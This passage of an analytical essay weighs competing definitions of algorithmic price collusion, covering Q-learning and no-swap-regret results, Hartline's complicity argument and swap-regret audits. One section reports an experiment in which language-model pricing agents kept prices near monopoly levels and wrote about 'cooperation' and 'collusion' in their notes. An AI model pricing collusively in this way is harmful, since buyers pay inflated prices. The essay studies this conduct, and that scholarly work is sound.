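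Other learning programs respond more selectively. Banerjee trained neural networks in the same type of market and moved one seller's price up or down by two steps on the price grid for five rounds. The other seller lowered its price by about 0.06 after a cut and raised it by about 0.10 after an increase. Banerjee interprets this as punishing cuts and accommodating increases. However, the programs chose among moves defined relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or going one step lower, so they would tend to follow the rival in both directions. Sellers that adapted without giving up profit would also produce this pattern, because a seller's most profitable price in such a market rises and falls with its rival's.

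The no-swap-regret learner deters the optimizer more thoroughly than the Q-learning programs deter each other, because even long-run plans gain only a vanishing amount per round against it. If a threat is anything that makes undercutting unprofitable, the learner is more threatening than the Q-learning programs, even though it has no retaliation rule and their price wars led economists to describe them as punishing.

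Following den Boer and colleagues, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso prefer not to speak of threats. They hold that algorithms are neither tempted nor deterred, and that it is more useful to ask whether each one is a best response to the other. The 2024 equilibrium approximately passes that test, while both programs passed it exactly in only one of the 1,024 Q-learning pairs. But passing the test doesn't establish collusion, because two sellers that always charge the competitive price also pass it.

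### Four pricing rules compared

The three meanings give different answers for the grim trigger, a price-matching rule, a no-swap-regret learner and the optimizer's static distribution.

| Pricing rule | Retaliation rule in the code? | Retaliation costly to the punisher? | Makes undercutting unprofitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes, if the rival keeps charging more | Yes, if sellers are patient |
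| Matching the rival's last price | It follows cuts, but protects no particular price | No | For one lasting cut, but not for repeated cuts |
| No-swap-regret learner | Not in the standard algorithms | Only in a vanishing share of rounds | Yes, apart from vanishing gains |
| Static price distribution | No | No | No, because it never responds |

Price matching is the hardest rule to classify. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) describes a pricing algorithm as a mapping from a competitor's price to one's own, and price matching is the simplest example. It reduces the rival's gain from a cut, but it doesn't prescribe a price path. It matches increases as well as cuts, so it would keep prices low if they started low.

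Matching is not a costly punishment either. When a rival charges 0.90, a seller earns 0.45 by matching that price and would earn 0.89 by charging 0.89. The matching seller gives up profit, but it does so by responding less harshly than an ordinary competitor, which would undercut the rival.

How well price matching deters undercutting depends on how quickly the seller matches. If it matches before any customer buys, a rival that cuts its price from 1 to 0.90 only lowers its own profit from 0.50 to 0.45. If it matches one round later, the rival gains 0.40 in the first round and loses 0.05 in every later round, so the losses cancel the gain after eight later rounds.

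But a rival that knows about the delay can do much better. It can lower its price by one cent each round, from 0.99 to 0.87, staying one cent below the matching seller. It then charges 1 for one round, which brings the matching seller back to 1, and starts again. It wins thirteen of every fourteen rounds and earns about 0.86 a round. Like the Q-learning programs, the delayed matching rule deters a simple price cut but not a well-planned series of them.

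The 2024 equilibrium therefore contains a threat only in the widest sense, and only on one side. Harrington's definition requires all firms to adopt a reward-punishment scheme, and the optimizer has none. He also calls a scheme a collusive strategy only if prices are supra-competitive when every firm adopts it. The learner's algorithm does not meet this condition, because two no-swap-regret learners end up at competitive prices.

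When the algorithm faces another learner, it follows price cuts until prices are competitive. It would follow the optimizer's price cuts in the same way, which gives the optimizer a reason to keep prices high. A definition of "threat" broad enough to cover this response would also cover the algorithm's response to another learner, which is ordinary competition.

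## The case for a wider definition

Anyone who wants to classify the 2024 equilibrium as collusion can remove threats from the definition of collusion, rather than broaden the word "threat" to include the learner's adaptation.

### Two proposals

The broadest proposal is to call every supra-competitive outcome collusion, whatever produced it. A 2024 paper by Ibrahim Abada, Joseph Harrington, Xavier Lambin and Janusz Meylahn defines collusion in nearly this way, and Fish and colleagues applied its definition to language models. According to Bichler and colleagues, that definition also requires the high prices to persist and the learning algorithms to be relevant to real markets.

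A narrower proposal, the equilibrium definition, would count high prices as collusion only if each seller's algorithm is a best response to the others and each seller earns more than it would at competitive prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues do not state their own definition, but this one fits their reasons for wanting a change. They stress that neither seller has much incentive to switch algorithms, and that the optimizer is "implicitly cooperating" with the learner rather than exploiting it.

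The definitions disagree about two of the cases described so far.

| What keeps prices high | Reward-punishment definition | Outcome definition | Equilibrium definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers using a grim trigger | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |
| A no-swap-regret learner and a static optimizer | Not collusion | Collusion | Collusion |
| Two UCB programs whose experiments coincide | Not collusion | Collusion | Not collusion, since a seller could gain by switching |

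Harrington's name on the 2024 paper is surprising because, as Chica and colleagues note, he had argued that collusion should be identified by strategies, not high prices. The paper's definition is both wider and narrower than his earlier one. It covers the UCB programs, which do not use punishment, but excludes a grim trigger written by two programmers, because no algorithm learned it.

The two definitions may have different purposes. In his May 2018 draft, *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, Harrington was working out which pricing algorithms the law should prohibit, so he needed to describe a kind of conduct. The 2024 paper reviews a field of research, and researchers can reasonably define their subject by the outcome they want to explain. His co-authorship is therefore weak evidence that he has given up the earlier definition.

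The 2024 definition may not even cover the equilibrium between the learner and the optimizer. The equilibrium would qualify if the optimizer's software had found its price distribution by trial and error, but if a programmer had calculated the Stackelberg leader strategy and entered it, the high prices would be partly the result of human design.

Some researchers already use the term broadly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) treats algorithmic collusion as a form of tacit collusion. It quotes the OECD's description of tacit collusion as anti-competitive coordination that firms achieve without an explicit agreement, by "recognizing their mutual interdependence". The quoted passage doesn't mention punishment.

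In their 2026 article on online learning algorithms, Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" in the "broad outcome-based sense", to mean only that prices are supra-competitive. They add that whether such prices are collusion in a stricter legal or economic sense depends on the mechanism, and on whether several firms' choices help to sustain them. Even under this broad definition, most of the algorithms they tested priced competitively, and the published version describes the risk of algorithmic collusion as often overstated.

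Cho and Williams call prices above the competitive level "collusive outcomes" and use Harrington's definition for collusion itself. Under these definitions, a market can have collusive outcomes without collusion, and they argue that any legal framework has to distinguish between the two.

### What the counterexample supports

The 2024 theorem suggests the following argument.

1. Economists define collusion by reward and punishment because they want to separate high prices that are an equilibrium from high prices that are a mistake.
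2. The learner and the optimizer keep prices high in equilibrium, and neither algorithm encodes a threat.
3. The definition therefore misses a case that economists meant it to include.

The obvious objection is that the theorem refutes a claim about markets, not a definition. An economist could accept the proof and conclude that sellers have a third way to keep prices high, and that this third way is not collusion.

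The reply depends on whether its first premise is true. That premise fits the 2020 paper by Calvano and his co-authors, who used the scheme to tell an equilibrium from a failure to optimise. But if that is the scheme's only role in the definition, the scheme is a stand-in for equilibrium, and the theorem shows that it is an imperfect one. The equilibrium definition would be better because it directly tests whether the algorithms are best responses to each other.

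The premise fits Harrington's account less well, because he treats the scheme as something all the firms adopt together. A market where one seller never reacts to the other has no such scheme, however stable the prices are. The counterexample therefore challenges economists who care about threats as a sign of equilibrium much more than it challenges those who care about threats because they link the firms' conduct.

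### Harm to consumers

A buyer who pays 0.74 for something that would cost 0.02 under competition loses 0.72, whether the sellers are threatening each other, making mistakes or playing the 2024 equilibrium. If competition policy is meant to prevent such losses, the definition of collusion should not depend on what caused them.

Bichler and colleagues quote a short version of this argument, that "[h]arm to consumers comes from supra-competitive prices" and not from the pricing rules or the learning algorithms behind them. They attribute it to *Collusion by mistake*, a 2024 article by Abada, Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov. Two of the three also worked on the 2024 definition, but Harrington did not co-write the article.

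Critics can object that price floors, market power and honest mistakes also raise prices, and that nobody would call these collusion. Market power alone does not meet the outcome definition, because supra-competitive prices are those above the stage-game equilibrium, not those above cost. In the logit market with τ = 10, for instance, a price of 0.20 does not count as collusion, even though the good costs nothing to make.

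The same reasoning applies to a price floor. If the law forbids prices below 0.50 in the Bertrand game, both sellers charge 0.50, and neither can gain by changing its price. This is the equilibrium of the stage game under the law, so 0.50 is the competitive price. The example is a problem only if the benchmark is the price sellers would charge without the law, as it is in Harrington's presentation of the example.

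Mistakes are a problem for the outcome definition. The UCB programs that Hansen and colleagues studied reached the monopoly price because each ignored its rival, and it would be strange to call that collusion. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Roth told Quanta Magazine, adding that historically this has not been illegal.

The harm argument can also count against a wider definition. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market without collusion, and that regulators and scholars have concentrated on collusion and overlooked this wider problem. On that view, regulators should look beyond collusion, which they can do without changing its definition.

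Supporters of a wider definition can reply that the label affects what regulators feel able to do. The economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine that regulators find it very hard to object to a price without some notion of a threat or an agreement. But a new definition in economics would not give regulators legal powers. Although the harm argument is a good reason to worry about high prices of every kind, it is a much weaker reason to call all of them collusion.

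### Prices that last

The argument from stability favours the equilibrium definition over the outcome definition. Firms may correct costly mistakes as their software improves, but when high prices are an equilibrium, better software gives no firm a reason to lower them. A definition meant to cover the high prices that competition won't remove should therefore include these equilibria and exclude the mistakes.

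However, the 2024 equilibrium is less secure than this suggests, because the learner would lose so little by charging less. If it charged 0.40 instead of a price just below 1 in the version with continuous prices, it would still earn 0.37 a round, but the optimizer's profit would fall from 0.37 to 0.03, and the average price from 0.74 to 0.40. Even if the optimizer made the top price more profitable for the learner by 0.01 a round, a seller that wanted to drive its rival out of the market might give that up.

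The competitive equilibrium has the same weakness. When both sellers charge 0.02 on the one-cent grid, either could switch to 0.01 without losing profit and leave its rival with nothing. Economists still treat 0.02 as an equilibrium price because an equilibrium requires only that neither seller can gain by changing its own price. Demanding more of the 2024 equilibrium would be inconsistent.

A more serious difficulty is that high prices caused by mistakes can also last. A program that never learned the value of undercutting earns a steady profit, and its records show no sign of a problem. The naive collusion that Chica and colleagues describe could persist for years if neither firm reviews its software. By contrast, the 2024 equilibrium would end if one more seller entered with a no-swap-regret algorithm. How long high prices last therefore depends on who enters the market and how closely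 firms check their programs, as well as on whether the algorithms are in equilibrium.

The requirement that all sellers profit also excludes less than it seems to. Competitive profits in the Bertrand game are close to zero, and a no-regret learner always earns a share of the profits when its rival does well. So on a fine enough price grid, any optimizer that earns a substantial profit against such a learner meets the requirement.

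### Committing to an algorithm

Another argument for a wider definition is that a firm commits itself to a way of pricing when it deploys an algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues see this commitment as the source of high prices in their model. If rivals can work out how a firm's algorithm responds, they will take those responses into account when they set their own prices. Firms can then reach high prices through their choice of software alone, without a meeting or a price war. A definition limited to punishment would miss the decision that raised prices.

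*Pricing with algorithms* models how this can happen. Two sellers' algorithms react to each other almost instantly, but each seller can replace its algorithm only at random times. Before choosing a new algorithm, the seller can try a few prices to see how the rival's algorithm responds. If there are only two prices, a seller has four algorithms to choose from: always charge the low price, always charge the high price, match the rival, or do the opposite of the rival.

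The market that Hansen and colleagues simulated satisfies the model's assumptions about demand. Each seller earns 0.144 a round if both charge the competitive price of 0.40, and 0.192 if both charge the monopoly price of 0.80. A seller that charges 0.40 while its rival charges 0.80 earns 0.240.

Suppose seller A always charges 0.40 and seller B can choose an algorithm. If B also always charged 0.40, each would earn 0.144, and this would be an equilibrium in an ordinary repeated game. But B can do better by matching A's price. This costs B nothing at first, because it still charges 0.40.

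The benefit comes when A gets its next chance to choose. B now copies A's price, so A can no longer undercut it. Both sellers will charge either 0.40 or 0.80, and A earns more at 0.80. A also adopts matching, because if it always charged 0.80, B could later switch to 0.40 and earn 0.240 for a while. The two algorithms then match each other at 0.80, and neither seller can gain by replacing its algorithm.

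Waiting for A's next move costs B very little. With an interest rate of 5% and an average of five chances a year to revise, B earns a discounted average profit of about 0.1915 a round by matching, compared with 0.144 if it had always charged 0.40.

Lamba and Zhuk prove that with two prices and linear demand, or with a common form of logit demand, the monopoly price is the only outcome. With more prices, each seller earns at least its competitive profit, and one or both eventually earn about half the monopoly profit or more. These results assume that a seller bases its choice only on the algorithm its rival is currently using. Without this assumption, the model has many more equilibria, some of them with much more conflict between the sellers.

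An earlier model by Bruno Salcedo (2015) also treats algorithms as short-run commitments that rivals can decipher. Lamba and Zhuk call it "remarkably elegant" but object that its main result covers only a limiting case in which sellers cannot revise their algorithms.

Experimenters can impose that limiting case. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants choose a complete pricing algorithm from a fixed menu and cannot change it during the game. Choosing an algorithm is then a one-shot game, but high prices can still be an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the "win-stay, lose-match" rule leads both sellers to charge the monopoly price of 10 and earn 5 a period, five times what they earn in the competitive equilibrium.

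All the high-price equilibria described so far in this part of the argument rely on firms matching each other's price cuts. A critic could say that the reward-punishment definition already covers them, or nearly does, so they give no reason to widen it. The argument from commitment needs an example in which nobody retaliates.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) use high-frequency data to show that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, all firms can charge higher prices if just one of them adopts the better pricing technology.

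The same demand figures illustrate the idea when prices can take any value. Suppose seller B's software always charges whatever price is most profitable given A's current price, while A changes its price only occasionally. A knows that if it raises its price by three cents, B will raise its own by one cent, so A will lose fewer customers than if B's price stayed the same. A's best price is then about 0.46, and B responds with about 0.42. A's profit rises from 0.144 to 0.146, and B's rises to 0.158.

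Neither seller punishes the other here, and neither can gain by changing its own algorithm. Both earn more than they would at competitive prices, so this counts as collusion under the equilibrium definition. That is hard to accept, because B only maximises its current profit and A only anticipates B's reply. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* calls such mechanisms "non-collusive", and in a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown wrote that algorithms can raise prices "without the need for collusion".

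Supporters of the equilibrium definition could answer that prices in this example hardly rise. A's price moves only 14% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and B's only 5%. These supporters could require prices to reach some minimum fraction of the monopoly price, as the 2024 theorem does. But collusion would then be partly a matter of degree, and the same two algorithms could count as colluding in one market and competing in another.

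Lamba and Zhuk describe the outcome of their commitment model as collusion, while Brown and MacKay describe theirs as competitive, although both models rely on fast responses and temporary commitment. The models show that the choice of an algorithm can raise prices by itself, but not that firms which choose one independently are colluding.

### What a search for retaliation misses

Investigators who define collusion by punishment will look for punishment. They can force a price cut and watch the response, or read the code, as Harrington proposes. A market could pass both tests while buyers pay close to the monopoly price. One argument for a wider definition is that the narrow one could lead investigators to clear such a market.

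This concern is more pressing in real markets, where the evidence rarely shows why prices are high. The best-known example of such evidence is the study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, published in 2024. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that AI-based pricing software seems to have become widely available to German stations in 2017. Germany's price-disclosure policy for petrol supplied the data for the study, but it also lets pricing algorithms collect training data and monitor rivals perfectly.

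Margins rose 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software, so a station that had earned 10 cents a litre above cost would now earn about 13. Bichler and colleagues report that margins did not change at stations with no local competitor. Software that was only better at estimating demand should have helped those stations too, so the increase probably came from how the two stations' prices affected each other.

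The programs may have produced that pattern by learning to punish price cuts or to match each other's prices, or because their experiments coincided. There was no effect when only one station adopted, which is some evidence against explanations that require only a single fast algorithm, as in the example based on Brown and MacKay's model. But this does not show which of the other explanations is right, and Clark and Ershov note that developers reveal little about how their software works.

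It is therefore unclear whether these stations colluded under the reward-punishment definition, but they did under the outcome definition unless their earlier prices were below the competitive level.

The objection to this argument is that a weakness in the tests is a reason to improve them, and that the outcome definition also has a measurement problem, because an investigator has to know the competitive price to apply it. Bichler and colleagues could calculate that price because they had written the demand functions. In one of their simulated markets, neither seller has costs and the competitive price is 0.40. If one seller's cost rises to 0.20, its competitive price becomes 0.50. An investigator who overlooked that cost would conclude that the seller, charging 0.50, was a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, when it was pricing competitively.

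The German study largely avoided this problem by comparing margins before and after stations adopted the software. Investigators can't make that comparison in a market where sellers have always used algorithms. The equilibrium definition would require even more information. An investigator would have to show that no seller could have earned more with a different algorithm, and the petrol data can't show that for even one station.

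## The case that it is not collusion

In a short note from February 2026, Jason Hartline objects to a wider definition because only one of the two sellers in the 2024 equilibrium prices uncompetitively. He agrees that prices are above the competitive level, but he attributes this to the optimizer alone. The learner competes as well as it can, and one seller cannot collude by itself.

### The argument in five steps

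1. Collusion requires at least two sellers to be complicit, so the choices of each must help to explain the high prices.
2. Any reasonable definition of collusion must therefore leave each seller a reasonable way of pricing that does not count as collusion.
3. Sellers use algorithms because they don't know the demand they face. A good algorithm must at least learn the most profitable price when demand is static, meaning that each price has the same chance of a sale in every round.
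4. While demand is static, nobody can tell a seller that learns to best respond from a seller with a good algorithm.
5. An outcome in which all sellers but one best respond to static demand is therefore not collusion.

The 2024 equilibrium fits the fifth step. The optimizer draws its price from a fixed distribution, so the learner faces static demand and best responds in almost every round.

Comparing the learner with a monopolist clarifies the fourth step. Against an optimizer that picks every price with equal probability, the learner's best price is 0.50. A monopolist whose customers' maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has the same best price, because at a price of x both sellers make a sale with probability 1 − x. An algorithm that records only its own prices and sales would record the same data in both markets and settle on the same price. If the learner's conduct is collusive,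 so is the monopolist's, even though the monopolist has nobody to collude with. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues allow that the learner's owner may have deployed the algorithm without knowing about the competition.

The argument has a gap between its second and fifth steps, because a definition could leave the learner some other way not to collude. When the optimizer plays its best distribution, for example, the learner could charge 0.40 instead of a price near 1 and lose almost nothing, while the buyer would save a great deal. A critic could say that charging 0.40 was the non-collusive option and the learner failed to take it. But the same rule would oblige a monopolist with the same sales data to charge 0.40, and it would make collusion depend on how a seller chooses between prices that are equally good for it. Hartline's choice to treat best responding as the non-collusive option is more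 natural, though his premises don't strictly require it.

### Whether the optimizer's pricing is reasonable

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call both sellers' algorithms reasonable, partly because each is a best response to the other in algorithm space. Hartline agrees that the learner's algorithm is reasonable but disagrees about the optimizer's. Competitive prices come from equilibria of the stage game, but a seller that optimizes over the whole repeated game considers how its prices today will affect its rival's later prices. Hartline thinks regulators have to curb this conduct if they want competitive prices.

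The grim trigger supports him. Two patient sellers that threaten each other with a permanent price war are also best responding to each other in algorithm space. If best responding were enough to make a strategy reasonable, the most familiar form of collusion would be reasonable too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can answer that they also require the algorithms to encode no threats. The disagreement is then about whether a seller that makes no threats may still plan around its rival's reactions.

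A ban on such planning would cover some conduct that looks harmless. In the earlier example based on Brown and MacKay's model, the slower seller charged 0.46 because it expected its faster rival to raise its own price too, though only to 0.42. With the rival at 0.42, the slower seller would have earned about 1.6% more in any single round by charging 0.41. By Hartline's standard this seller is pricing uncompetitively, although Brown and MacKay describe the outcome as competitive.

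Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, have since argued against using Nash equilibrium as the benchmark for competition between algorithms. They prove that in some games a broad class of learning algorithms never gets close to a Nash equilibrium, and they use correlated equilibrium instead. This does not affect the 2024 case, because both kinds of equilibrium cap prices in the Bertrand game at 0.02 on the one-cent grid.

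The two sides had already disagreed in interviews with Quanta Magazine in October 2025. Natalie Collina said that high prices can arise "in ways that kind of look reasonable from the outside." Hartline replied that "collusion is a two-way thing" and that a single player must have some way not to collude. He proposed banning every pricing algorithm except those with no swap regret, which would rule out the optimizer's algorithm. He acknowledged that the ban would not prevent every bad outcome when the permitted algorithms compete with humans.

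Aaron Roth had no remedy. Banning the learner's algorithm would make no sense, because prices fall if every seller uses it, and a fixed pricing rule like the optimizer's might be a natural choice for a seller on Amazon. "It's hard to figure out what to rule out," he said. Mallesh Pai thought the 2024 result was important partly because regulators would find such prices hard to challenge.

Roth and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Hartline's note, but their 2024 paper suggests one. It stresses that the learner shares in the profits and has no reason to leave the arrangement.

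### What complicity means

A supporter of a wider definition could reject Hartline's first step. Economists often describe a market without blaming anyone in it, as when they call it concentrated or in equilibrium, and they could use "collusion" the same way. Even the standard examples involve little blame. The Q-learning programs in the 2020 experiment had no instruction to collude, and a firm that installed one might never find out what the program had learned.

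Hartline wants a definition that makes sense in law as well as in computer science. A purely descriptive definition would be awkward in law, where each firm has to be able to work out from a rule what to avoid. His first step is much less persuasive for researchers who only want a name for a kind of market. They could also use Cho and Williams's term, "collusive outcomes", and keep "collusion" for cases where someone is responsible.

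If collusion requires complicity, complicity must mean more than helping to cause high prices. The learner does help to cause them, since the buyer would pay at most 0.02 if the learner always charged 0.02, but so does any seller that could have charged less.

Collusion also has to mean more than passing information through prices. A seller that reacts to patterns in its rival's behaviour can sometimes earn more than it would have at any fixed price. When it can, the history of play contains valuable information. Hartline and colleagues prove that for any no-swap-regret algorithm, and any rival algorithm from a broad class, there are games in which play stays well away from every equilibrium where such information is worthless. Sellers that are only learning to compete can therefore pass information to each other unintentionally. The same article lists the 2024 theorem among studies of how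 to manipulate learning algorithms, separately from its discussion of algorithmic collusion.

A more useful test is what a seller would do to stop colluding. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, which two of the 2024 researchers wrote with Meena Jagadeesan shortly before Hartline's note, treats a switch to no-regret pricing as a defection from the high-price equilibrium. By this test the no-regret learner is not complicit, because it already prices as a defecting seller would.

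However, defecting does not always bring prices down to the competitive level. In the paper's simplest example, applied to two sellers, both charge 1 and each threatens to charge 0.50 forever if anyone charges less. If one seller switches to a no-regret algorithm, it undercuts the other, which drops to 0.50, and the seller that switched settles at 0.49. The buyer still pays nearly 25 times the highest competitive price on the one-cent grid, even though the seller that switched now does everything Hartline asks.

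Defection has more effect in larger markets. If a seller with no more than the median profit switches to no-regret pricing in a market of N sellers, the long-run average price is at most about (1 + ln N)/N. This bound is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. The bound holds only if the other sellers' algorithms don't know who has defected. If they do, they can keep prices high however many sellers there are.

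### What the learner's owner knows and earns

Suppose the learner's owner has read the 2024 paper. The owner deploys a no-swap-regret algorithm because it expects a rival to respond with the optimizer's distribution, and it earns 0.36 a round instead of the 0.01 it would earn under competition. By Hartline's argument this is still not collusion, because the algorithm sets the prices a good algorithm would set, whatever its owner hoped for. This seems right, since a regulator that told sellers to use such algorithms could hardly punish a seller for welcoming the higher profit.

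The verdict is much less convincing if the two owners meet beforehand and decide who will be the learner and who will be the optimizer. Their prices would be the same as in the 2024 equilibrium, but this would be an ordinary cartel. Hartline's fifth step is therefore too strong as a claim about everything firms might do, though it holds for definitions based only on how the algorithms price. In his note, Hartline limits the conclusion in roughly this way by referring to an "algorithmically reasonable definition", and he describes collusion in legal theory as a matter of agreements.

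The learner's profit explains why its owner would keep the algorithm, but it does not show that the learner is complicit. Any seller gains when its rival charges too much, and it can gain more than the rival does. For example, if the optimizer sets a price of 1 in 80% of rounds, the learner earns about 0.80 a round and the optimizer 0.18. Assigning responsibility in proportion to profit would then put most of it on the learner, which only responded to its rival.

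### The strategist and the ignorant seller

In his January 2026 review, Hartline describes two sellers that are hard to classify under any definition of collusion. One commits to a high price because it has worked out that its rival will respond with a fairly high price, which leaves both better off. The other posts the same high price without knowing whether it is a good one.

In the logit market with τ = 10, for example, a strategist charges 0.59 in every round and its rival learns to charge 0.46, so both earn more than they would under competition. If an ignorant seller instead charges 0.59 because a supplier once suggested that price, and never reconsiders it, its rival also learns to charge 0.46. Prices, expected sales and expected profits are the same in both cases.

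A definition based on prices has to treat these markets alike. Hartline accepts this, and classes both the strategist and the ignorant seller as uncompetitive and the rival in each market as competitive. The outcome definition instead calls both markets collusive, which means that the rival in the second market is colluding with a seller that may not know it has a rival. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "collusion", and it is perhaps the best argument for Hartline's complicity requirement.

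The equilibrium definition also ignores intent, but it depends on how profitable the seller's price happens to be. If the ignorant seller made a worse mistake and charged 1, it would earn slightly less and could gain by switching to 0.59. The market would then not count as collusive, even though buyers would pay an average of 0.83 instead of 0.49.

An investigator could instead look beyond prices. Internal documents might show that the strategist had modelled its rival's response. The investigator could also wait for the market to change. If the rival began to charge the competitive price of 0.20 whatever happened, the strategist would have a reason to cut its price, while the ignorant seller would probably carry on as before. But neither method works well if the strategist is software that found 0.59 by trial and error and its owner never asked why that price was profitable.

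Hartline concludes that regulators have to act against both kinds of seller to ensure competitive prices, and admits that this may be difficult in practice. Under his approach, regulators don't have to investigate intent, but they also restrict sellers that are only careless.

### Language models that lead and follow

The difference between a strategist and an ignorant seller is especially unclear when the seller is a language model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied a four-seller version of the market in the 2020 experiment. In this version, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The sellers were the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, run with as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. Each model was told to maximise long-run profit and saw the last 20 rounds of prices, but it did not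 know the demand function and could not communicate with the others.

Lee tested eleven combinations of models: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers using each of two models, and one with all four models. Each combination was run 20 times for 200 rounds. The table gives results from the last 50 rounds for seven of the combinations. Profit gain is measured as in the 2020 experiment, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

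| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, far above the monopoly price, before it had any information about demand. Claude always opened at 2.50. Both models adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. Lee therefore describes Gemini as an anchor that raises the level at which prices settle. But none of the differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts remains significant on the study's main statistical test after correction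 for multiple comparisons.

Tsoukalas (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, finds that collusion between language models is fragile when they differ as much as they typically would in real use. In Lee's markets with all four models, half of the runs ended near the competitive level, which fits that finding. Across all mixed markets, however, the average profit gain was 31%, not significantly different from the 40% in single-model markets.

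The models that kept prices up earned less than their lower-priced rivals. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 59%, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%. The difference lasted because Gemini seldom responded to being undercut. After the first 30 rounds of its markets, it cut its price following only 22% of new undercuts. Lee compares this to a 1983 model of price leadership by Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors, in which a cartel keeps the price up and the sellers outside it earn more per unit than its members.

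Neither model was best responding to the other sellers' prices. The demand function implies that, at the average prices above, a DeepSeek seller that cut its price to about 1.51 would have earned roughly 30% more in that round, and a Gemini seller that cut to about 1.50 would have earned nearly 50% more. DeepSeek therefore differs from the learner in the 2024 equilibrium, which responds sensibly to a rival that charges too much, so Hartline's fifth step does not rule out collusion in this market.

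Hartline's argument shows when an outcome is not collusion but gives no test for when one is, so it does not establish that the sellers colluded. Both models priced uncompetitively, and each could have charged less. His premises do not settle whether two such sellers are complicit or merely made similar mistakes. The same question arises for the UCB programs whose experiments coincided.

The other definitions give different results for Lee's markets. The outcome definition covers the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, since its high prices persisted. On price alone, it would also cover the market with four GPT sellers, where prices drifted above the monopoly level. The equilibrium definition excludes the GPT market because its sellers earned less than they would have under competition. It probably also excludes the other market, because undercutting seems to have been profitable and rivals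 seldom responded to it, although Lee did not test how they would respond to a cut as large as the one to 1.51.

The models rarely retaliated in settled markets, which counts against collusion under the reward-punishment definition. But they retaliated more often at the start. In rounds 2 to 30, Gemini cut its price after 51% of new undercuts and DeepSeek after 63%. Early price wars may have taught the models not to undercut, or the models may have been competing until they stopped adjusting their prices. Forcing a price cut in a settled market would help to distinguish these explanations.

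The models' notes offer some evidence of intent, but it is hard to interpret. Cooperation or coordination came up in Gemini's notes in 53% of rounds, and collusion in 23%. Yet in four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the sellers all stayed at 3.00, a price an ignorant seller might have picked, and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Lee also cautions that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it chose its price.

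## Testing each seller for competitive behaviour

The language models in Lee's markets clearly priced uncompetitively, but whether they colluded depends on a disputed definition. A regulator could therefore test each seller separately for competitive behaviour without defining collusion. Hartline calls a seller's behaviour competitive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. Swap regret is the extra profit per round that the seller could have earned by replacing each of its prices with a better one.

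Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose requiring pricing algorithms to behave competitively and design a statistical audit to check whether they do. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, use a similar standard, calling a firm competitive if its price in every round maximises its expected profit in that round, given how the other firms behave.

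A seller can meet either standard whatever its rivals do. Both also allow sellers' prices to move together for innocent reasons. For example, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, so they can all charge more then without colluding.

Chassang and Ortner point out that a seller may fail the test without having colluded, because it misjudged its rivals or made mistakes. The case for requiring sellers to pass is that good algorithms already keep swap regret low, so complying should be little burden for an honest seller.

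### Why ordinary regret is not enough

Ordinary regret compares a seller's results only with those of the best single price, so it is a low standard for a seller that knows something about its customers. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. The most a buyer would pay for each product is a random number between 0 and 1, and the buyer picks whichever product is the better value. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

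Suppose the seller with the higher cost always charges 0.66. The other seller can recognise buyers who would pay at most 0.50 for either product. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, earning about 0.178 a round. No single price would have earned it more than 0.177, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned 0.013 more a round by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Swap regret includes this loss because it is calculated separately for the rounds at 0.66.

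*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that ordinary regret is also an inadequate test when no seller has private information. In its example market, a seller can manipulate any rival that uses a mean-based no-regret algorithm, such as exponential weights. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price for a fixed fraction of the game, and both earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium.

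The manipulator in Deng and colleagues' earlier example had high regret, so a test of ordinary regret would have exposed it. In the 2025 example, both sellers' ordinary regret vanishes, so both would pass. They could not both pass a test of swap regret, because play between two sellers with vanishing swap regret approaches a correlated equilibrium, which does not happen here.

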